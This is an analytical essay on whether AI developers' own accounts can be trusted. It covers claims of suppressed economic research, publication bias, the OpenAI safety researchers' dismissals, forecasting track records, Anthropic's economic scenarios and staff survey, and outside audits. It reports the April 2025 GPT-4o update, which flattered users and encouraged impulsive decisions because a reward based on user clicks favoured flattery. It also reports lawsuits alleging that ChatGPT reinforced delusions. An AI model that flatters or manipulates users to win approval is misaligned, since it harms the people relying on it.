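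OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Friedlander and Cunningham could both be right, because a team can grow and publish more while becoming more selective about which findings it releases.

The team's place in the company gives some reason for concern. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane's job is presumably easier when legislators are not alarmed about employment. Until October 2024, the economists belonged to the AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, advised executives and the board on preparing for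 very advanced AI. When Brundage resigned, OpenAI moved the economists and split up the rest of his team.

Brundage's complaints were milder. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that "for me the constraints have become too much." He also thought he had probably been biased while working there, despite trying not to be, and that people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2024), Altman had criticized Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly faulted the company.

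None of this identifies a particular study that OpenAI buried. Most of *Wired*'s sources were anonymous, and departing employees may be biased about how important their work was. The accusation is plausible and consistent with several people's accounts, but it remains unproven.

OpenAI has since published a good deal on jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations, with 148 million American workers, by whether they face automation, reorganization, growth or little change. OpenAI filed it on its website under "Global Affairs", not "Research". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both findings could be true even if freelancers on other projects were getting fewer hours.

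If AI's effects are small, a company's report of small effects is not a sign of censorship. Four economists at the Federal Reserve, which does not sell AI, concluded that effects on the American labor market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They finished most of their analysis in June, so they could have missed a recent change, but their conclusion makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's economists must be hiding a large effect.

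OpenAI's best answer to Cunningham may be the data it released in October 2026. Outside researchers can download figures on how consumers use ChatGPT for work, covering 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026)). An economist who suspects OpenAI of choosing convenient results can now run a different analysis. But the data covers only consumers, so it would not include an insurer that processes claims through its own connection to a model, or the people that insurer dismissed.

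### Three dismissals

Employees can correct a company's public account only if they feel safe speaking. In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, which had both been normal before. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

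OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time and not leaked to the press. OpenAI answered their letter with a memo to staff and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

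Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the rules and what the three shared. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. Whoever is right, cautious staff will talk to outsiders less if they can't tell which conversations are allowed.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank with about 30 staff, according to The Decoder. The Institute combined three existing teams: one that tests the limits of what models can do, one that studies how people use them, and one that does economic research. Early hires included Matt Botvinick from Google DeepMind, the economist Anton Korinek, and Zoe Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI.

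The Institute studies jobs, misuse, the values that AI systems express, and how people can keep control of systems that improve themselves. Anthropic says the goal is to tell the world what the company is learning about these problems as it builds the technology. The research is also supposed to affect Anthropic's decisions, such as how to release a product, and Anthropic expects it to become an important source of information for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors.

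That last connection could be valuable, since the Institute could give the trustees a source that isn't trying to release a product. But its staff are Anthropic employees, so the trustees would still be relying on the company's own account.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose title is Head of Public Benefit, leads the Institute. As a co-founder, he can defend an awkward report to the chief executive much more easily than a hired economist can. But he also holds a founder's stake in Anthropic, and very few research directors stand to gain or lose as much from what their staff find. OpenAI's economists report instead to someone whose job is persuasion.

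Anthropic's researchers have published findings that were bad for its business, some of them before the Institute existed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. This result was unwelcome because programming is one of Anthropic's largest markets.

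*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs or making decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, which should worry anyone who trains a model to please its users.

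These papers are better evidence of independence than a warning that AI will transform the economy. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of office work, which eWeek contrasts with OpenAI's caution. Such warnings take some courage, since David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. But they can also advertise the product, whereas a finding that programmers learn less when they use it doesn't make it look good.

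The Institute has promised more detail on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. Regulators badly need that information, but it would also impress investors. A tougher test of Anthropic's openness would be a study of customers that cut staff after buying Claude, reporting how many people they dismissed and what happened to those people. The study would require the customers' cooperation, and they might resent being asked.

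### How true findings can mislead

A company that publishes one or two unwelcome papers doesn't necessarily publish everything it finds. Suppose a developer's economists carry out ten sound studies of AI's effect on employment, each covering a different group of occupations of the same size. They estimate changes of −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2%. The average is −2%, or 20,000 jobs lost for every million.

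Now the company publishes only the five most favorable results: −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2%. These average 0, while the five unpublished results average −4%. Every published number is correct, every method would pass peer review, and the set looks balanced because two of the five papers report losses.

Readers can correct for this only if they know how many studies the company ran and how it chose which to publish. If they knew that it had run ten and released the best five, they could work out that each missing estimate was −2% or worse, so the average of all ten was −1% or worse. An estimate of −1% is still too optimistic, but it is much closer to the truth than 0.

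A company can publish good news sooner than bad without anyone planning it. A reviewer might ask for one more check on any estimate that seems alarming, and a manager might think a gloomy paper should wait until the company has a policy proposal to go with it. Each author could still truthfully say that the company had never suppressed their work. But if the bad news comes out a year after the good news, a legislature that votes in between will act on the good news alone.

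Cunningham complained about roughly this kind of selection. Because of it, the size of OpenAI's research program doesn't show that its published findings are unbiased. A company that ran twenty such studies and published the best ten would have twice as many papers, but they would be just as biased.

The remedies are familiar from medicine, where researchers register trials before running them:

- The company could post a short public notice when it begins a study, stating the question and the main measure.
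- It could promise to release the result by a fixed date, whatever it is, and explain any study it abandons.
- People who answer for sales, lobbying or public relations could check drafts for customers' private data but have no power to stop a paper.
- Outside researchers could get the underlying data, so that they can ask questions the company didn't.

A registry would do the most for the least money. If the developer had registered all ten studies in advance, anyone could see that five were missing. The developer could still withhold confidential details and publish only the average of the ten results. But registration can't reveal a study that the company never started, and a company that expected bad news might start fewer. So the company should not be the only one choosing the questions. The Trust could order some of the Institute's studies, for example, which would also strengthen the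 connection between them.

### The update that flattered users

A company that publishes everything can still fail to find out what it needs to know. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), was unusually frank about why it had released the update. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had gone beyond compliments to encouraging anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

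Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers, with a score called a reward, and making high-scoring answers more likely. In this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked helpful alone, but together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

As an invented example, suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If clicks make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer wins 7 to 6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one.

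OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good. The company also gave the model to a small share of users and compared them with others, and those who had it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It relied on the test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

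The trial with users was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. A trial ten times as large would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. OpenAI was collecting the evidence that a business normally wants about its customers, and that evidence favored the harmful behavior.

AI companies had already studied this danger. Strauss and colleagues list Anthropic's earlier work on sycophancy among the rare company papers on such problems. OpenAI wrote in its review that its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that this work had not become part of the release process. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had reported a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have been more a symptom of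 loneliness than a cause. Still, the result gave OpenAI good reason to check whether its next model would encourage dependence.

OpenAI deserves credit for explaining the mistake within a week and identifying the warning it had overridden. Very few companies describe their own errors in such detail. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers looked good.

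But OpenAI found this error because it was obvious. Users posted screenshots of absurd praise, and the company could still restore the old model. If an update made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over six months, they would have no screenshot to post, and the usual measures would show satisfied customers who came back often. Gizmodo cites a November 2025 *New York Times* report that accused OpenAI of knowing that an addictive chatbot could harm users' mental health and pursuing the design anyway.

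In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Only OpenAI could have produced this estimate, and it had obvious reasons not to. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made those people better or worse, because many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may have found help in the conversation. Finding out would require comparing them with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT.

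### The states' lawsuits

State governments are asking courts to look into what OpenAI knew. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

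OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Protections that lead the industry might still be inadequate, and those added after an injury don't show whether the product was safe when the injury happened. The states will have to do more than show that terrible things happened to people who used ChatGPT, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have come to harm anyway.

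The claim that OpenAI misled the public may be easier to test than the claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Testing the first claim requires comparing what the company said with what its staff had found, and lawyers can demand internal test results and messages that researchers could not get by asking. Because OpenAI was candid in its review of the April update, lawyers may also quote its statement that it went ahead despite some testers' doubts.

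## How good have developers' forecasts been?

Anyone can check a precise forecast once its date has passed, without seeing the company's internal messages, but most of developers' predictions are too vague. The precise ones suggest that developers are fairly good at predicting what AI will be able to do. Their record of predicting its effects on jobs is short and so far unimpressive.

### Scoring a forecast

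The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament that asked forecasters how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, put the chance at 2.3%, and subject experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Measured by squared error, where 0 is perfect, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But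 one bad miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, and it takes dozens of forecasts to tell skill from luck.

The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a chief executive privately thinks an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound exciting worsens it to 0.30, and saying 50% to sound cautious worsens it to 0.25.

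A chief executive who says only that something "could" happen avoids being held to a score, because they can choose afterwards what probability they meant. If the event never happens, the Brier score is 0.01 if "could" meant 10% and 0.81 if it meant 90%. Anthropic wrote in an early statement of its views that an impact like the industrial revolution's "could start to arrive soon – perhaps in the coming decade". It admitted that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong. Anthropic's economic policy paper also makes its forecast conditional, saying that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if capabilities continue to advance.

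A company can't earn a reputation for accuracy by issuing vague warnings. Such warnings can still be worth heeding, just as people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen.

### What AI would be able to do

Some of developers' boldest predictions about what AI would be able to do by a given date have held up well. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Well-informed people doubted that this was close. A few months earlier, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had argued that the industry's methods were producing "yes-men on servers", good at answering known questions and bad at asking new ones. In 2026 OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Carollo and colleagues cite it as an example of AI speeding up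 research. If Altman's "likely" meant 70%, his forecast earned a Brier score of 0.09, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Anthropic went further in March 2025, telling the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities. Progress in mathematics has since made that look much less far-fetched. It is harder to say whether AI has reached that level in most disciplines, partly because a computer can check a proof quickly, while a new drug takes years to test.

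Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has been saying since about 2011 that human-level AI has roughly even odds of arriving by 2028. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their combined answers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047. Legg's definition differs from the survey's, so we can't compare the dates exactly, but the researchers' date moved 13 years closer to his.

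Leaders have also been wrong, usually by predicting things too soon. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. It didn't arrive in 2025. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it was plainly false for the software industry as a whole, and he hadn't specified which he meant. He was still right about the direction of change. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked.

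These examples aren't a proper track record, because people remember striking hits and misses. To build one, someone would have to record every dated prediction when a company leader made it, along with what would count as success, and then grade them all. I can't fairly put a number on the result, but over the past few years outsiders who expected slow progress have clearly been less accurate than those leaders.

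### What AI would do to society

Developers' forecasts about particular jobs and industries have done worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who then worked at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, yet American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Radiologists also do other work, someone has to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and doctors may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper.

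Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive, but Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all well into 2026. They also judged its effect on national productivity to be small, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. A few companies may have changed a great deal. Even if none did, Altman's forecast wasn't strictly wrong, because he said only that this "may" happen.

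Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, he gave the date as the end of 2026. Year-long delays are common in drug development, but Hassabis presumably knew Isomorphic's plans better than anyone.

The best-known forecast about jobs is Amodei's. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That period runs until May 2030, so it's too early to call him wrong. It may never be possible to score his forecast, because he said "could" without giving a probability. He could have made it scorable by saying, for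 example, that there was a 40% chance of American unemployment reaching 10% in some month before June 2030.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In January 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of people without work or on very low wages. In May he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he again warned of lasting job losses, saying they might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Good forecasters change their minds, but Amodei didn't give probabilities, so we can't tell whether he changed his or was describing different possibilities.

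His May argument also depends heavily on the job. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers and AI takes over 90% of the work on each claim. The insurer then needs only 100 people to process the same claims, so all 1,000 will keep their jobs only if there are ten times as many claims. Companies might well want ten times as much software if programming becomes cheap, but cheaper processing won't bring insurers ten times as many claims, because claims result from events such as car crashes.

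### The labor market so far

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company did not yet "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". As evidence, Lichtenberg reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed workers, and the share of prime-working-age people with jobs was near its highest in decades. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many of the tasks people use Claude to automate.

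His reason was that AI is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. No job in the Labor Department's catalog consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, so people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. An earlier Anthropic study of about 2 million conversations similarly found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs (Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026)).

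McCrory also made his own forecast that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year. The forecast has a deadline, but "noticeably" is vague, and economists could argue for years about what caused any increase. If he is right and unemployment is still about 4.2% in July 2027, it would have to rise by almost six points in under three years to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. That would be extraordinary without a severe recession, but the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. It is to Anthropic's credit that its economist could publish something so awkward for its chief executive, although good news about jobs also helps a company with legislators.

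Unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of harm to beginners, the group Amodei was talking about. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a claims handler isn't counted as an unemployed claims handler. Payroll records are a better measure. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used them in 2025 and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Some economists attribute part of that fall to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology.

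Carollo and colleagues take a position between McCrory's and Amodei's. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is probably still to come. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found essentially no effect on pay or hours through 2024. So Amodei may have identified the right group of workers, but they have not yet lost anything close to half their jobs.

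### Three scenarios without probabilities

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, including McCrory, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. It is Anthropic's most detailed attempt to describe what comes next, but it deliberately makes no forecast. The model puts 62% of workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and assumes that AI directly affects only their work.

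The size of AI's effect depends mainly on three numbers:

- m, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
- d, the share of that work which people actually do with AI
- a, the gain in productivity where they do, measured as a logarithm

Since labor earns about 60% of income, the economy's overall efficiency rises by roughly 0.6 × m × d × a. In the middle scenario that is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%, and the full model gives 3.1%. GDP rises by more than this because higher returns attract investment, leaving the country with 14% more capital than it would have without AI.

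Who gains depends on other assumptions, including how often AI does a task alone, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how hard it is for a dismissed office worker to find a different kind of job.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
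| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
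| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the model, the economy without AI grows by 2% a year with 3.8% unemployment. Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10% unemployment that Amodei warned of. In that scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital get all the extra income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' losses would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. They note that no country has made transfers that large in response to a new technology.

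Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and write that "none of the three can be ruled out". They have decent reasons, since published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. All three scenarios also start from the same measurements in mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of that work, and they don't separate much until after 2027. A quiet labor market today is therefore consistent with all three. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how fast the inputs are changing, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

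A planner still needs probabilities for the paper's scenarios, because the same scenarios can support different forecasts. Suppose a state is deciding how much to put into its unemployment fund. It should expect average unemployment of 4.9% in 2030 if it gives the scenarios chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, but 8.1% if it gives them chances of 20%, 30% and 50%.

The model's results also depend on facts about labor markets that an AI company is in no special position to know. One is how quickly cognitive wages adjust, and Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for this speed. In the extreme scenario, if those wages adjust at once, they end up 42% lower than they would have been without AI, and 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If they adjust very slowly and nothing else in the model changes, they end up 3% higher, and 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Average wages in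 the same scenario could be anywhere from 9% lower to 30% higher, depending on how easily the economy adds capital.

The model probably understates some of the harm. In the model, a claims handler who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. It also leaves out recessions, so laid-off workers never cause further layoffs by spending less. In the other direction, it leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways automated research could speed up growth. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge all these limitations.

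Outsiders can still test the model, because Korinek and colleagues chose inputs that people can measure. If m, d and the other inputs turn out close to the substantial scenario's values in 2030 and unemployment is 9%, the model was wrong about how AI affects jobs, or something outside it went wrong. That makes it much more useful than saying that AI could transform the economy. Anyone who dislikes the assumptions can also enter their own in Anthropic's online version, *What will our economic future look like?*

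### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, the Anthropic Institute put mostly the same questions to 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026).

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
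| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The public and the staff had similar views of what AI can do now, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey. They disagreed about the future. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Korinek and colleagues' model, the median implied growth for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

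So the median Anthropic employee's answers imply faster growth than the scenario Anthropic calls "extreme". The company warned that these answers were not its official forecast, which is fair, since nobody asked the staff to predict GDP and many of them are not economists. But a reader who sees scenarios labelled "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" will naturally take the middle one as the sensible guess, and that scenario matches the answers of the median member of the public but not those of the median employee.

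The survey has some weaknesses. Park notes that the researchers excluded members of the public who answered "not sure", who made up 12% to 21% depending on the question. Employees could skip a question but could not answer "not sure". The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join. Its results were stable, though. When the pollster asked another 7,613 adults in September, implied growth was 5.6%, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

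Among both Anthropic staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment in general. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026) reports that staff expected unemployment of over 12% in 2030 and the public expected 8%, but a machine wrote that summary, so the figures need checking. If the 8% figure is right, the public expected much higher unemployment than the 4.6% that the model calculates from their other answers.

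That gloom would fit other surveys. In late 2025, 64% of nearly 52,000 Americans told Anthropic (2026) that they feared AI would cause job losses. In an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults, respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

### Why the staff expect more

Anthropic's employees may know more than outsiders. They use the newest tools all day, and some of them work on models nobody else has seen. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company was writing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts, and that junior roles made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. METR, with access to internal data, later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. People outside the company with similar experience also seem to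 worry more. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that, among the Claude users surveyed, those who reported the largest speedups were more concerned about losing jobs to AI, though presumably very few of them owned a stake in the company.

But people who use a tool all day can still misjudge it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools are far better now, so the result is weak evidence about today's speeds, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

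Those impressions matter because beliefs about time savings account for more of the gap in implied growth than anything else. Someone who finishes in a quarter of the time is four times as productive. Korinek and colleagues started their scenarios with gains of 35% to 57%, based on trials and leading firms. An earlier estimate from people's conversations with Claude was about fivefold. Anthropic's staff may work that much faster, since programming suits AI and the company has reorganized around it, but a county office or a dental practice won't necessarily do the same by 2030.

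Selection could produce the gap even if no one had learned anything. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic than people who find the idea silly. Colleagues then reinforce what new employees already believed.

Employees also have a financial interest, since many of them own shares. Anthropic ran the poll three months before it went public and published the results one month before. Nobody would have profited directly from exaggerating in an internal poll, but people find it easy to believe in a future that would make them rich. Employees' high expectations of unemployment don't rule out this bias, because a model that could put one worker in eight out of a job would be very valuable.

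People with a financial interest in AI still disagree about its effects. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI will spread quickly, and that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, as one published plan assumes (Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*).

Anthropic could find out a good deal about which explanation is right:

- It could survey new employees in their first week and again a year later. If they arrive expecting 17% growth, selection explains most of the gap.
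- It could put the same questions to programmers at other companies who use Claude as heavily but own no shares in AI companies. If their answers match those of Anthropic's programmers, experience probably matters more than money.
- It could compare employees who do similar work but own very different amounts of stock, and ask again after some of them have sold.

Only scoring the employees' forecasts can show whether they are right. In the survey, the researchers asked half the public respondents about 2027 and the other half about 2030, but asked every employee about 2030. They could easily have asked some employees about 2027 too, which would have let anyone start comparing the two groups' accuracy within about a year.

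### Did insiders do better?

The 2022 tournament comes closest to a fair comparison because its participants gave probabilities that others could score. On four measures of AI progress that could be checked by 2025, including the Mathematical Olympiad, subject experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Knowing the field helped, but both groups expected much less progress than occurred.

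Across all the questions that had come due, which also covered climate and health, the experts had no statistically significant advantage in accuracy over the superforecasters. Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions also had no clear relationship with how likely they thought a long-run catastrophe was. So even a developer that predicts every benchmark result correctly hasn't shown that it is right about what will happen to humanity or to workers such as claims handlers.

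Most of those experts didn't work for frontier developers. The same institute's newer panel, begun in 2025, includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. Its median expert expected much faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the leaders of the AI companies did. The institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of the other experts. If working in the industry gave people a clearer view of the future, their forecasts would probably differ from the others'. Perhaps only staff at the top few companies have that view. Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or later, so nobody can yet say whether the executives or the experts were more accurate.

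## What do outside assessors add to a company's own account?

Outside assessors can check a developer's current claims about its models, although nobody can score a forecast until its date has passed. Several assessors did this in 2026. They mostly agreed with the developers that the risk was low, but often for different reasons, and they found errors and omissions in the companies' accounts. Almost all of this work examined whether models were dangerous, and very little covered their effects on jobs, health or politics.

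### The case for auditing

A company's staff can misjudge a risk because they know their own models but not their rivals', and because they tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the system. They can also misjudge it because they would prefer a particular answer.

An outside assessor can offer information and perspective that a company lacks, which even a perfectly honest company should want. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, a comparison none of the four could have made alone. To correct for a company's bias, an assessor must also gain nothing from a reassuring verdict, see things the company would rather not show, and be free to publish. A consultant whom the company hires for advice may offer a useful outside perspective without correcting for that bias.

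In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with deep access to confidential information should verify developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more is not enough, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that do such assessments, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

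The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, so that they depend less on the company's word and can judge the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

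Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels. So for now, even a good audit can't rule out determined deception. A reader told that a model was "independently assessed" should ask how much the assessors took on trust.

The paper also warns that an audit's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

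### Agreeing for different reasons

A risk report is a developer's published argument that its models pose a stated level of risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found it inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

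A miscounted answer is a small mistake, though it matters more in a small survey. Finding it required the data and a willingness to check an answer that the company was happy with, but no special knowledge of AI.

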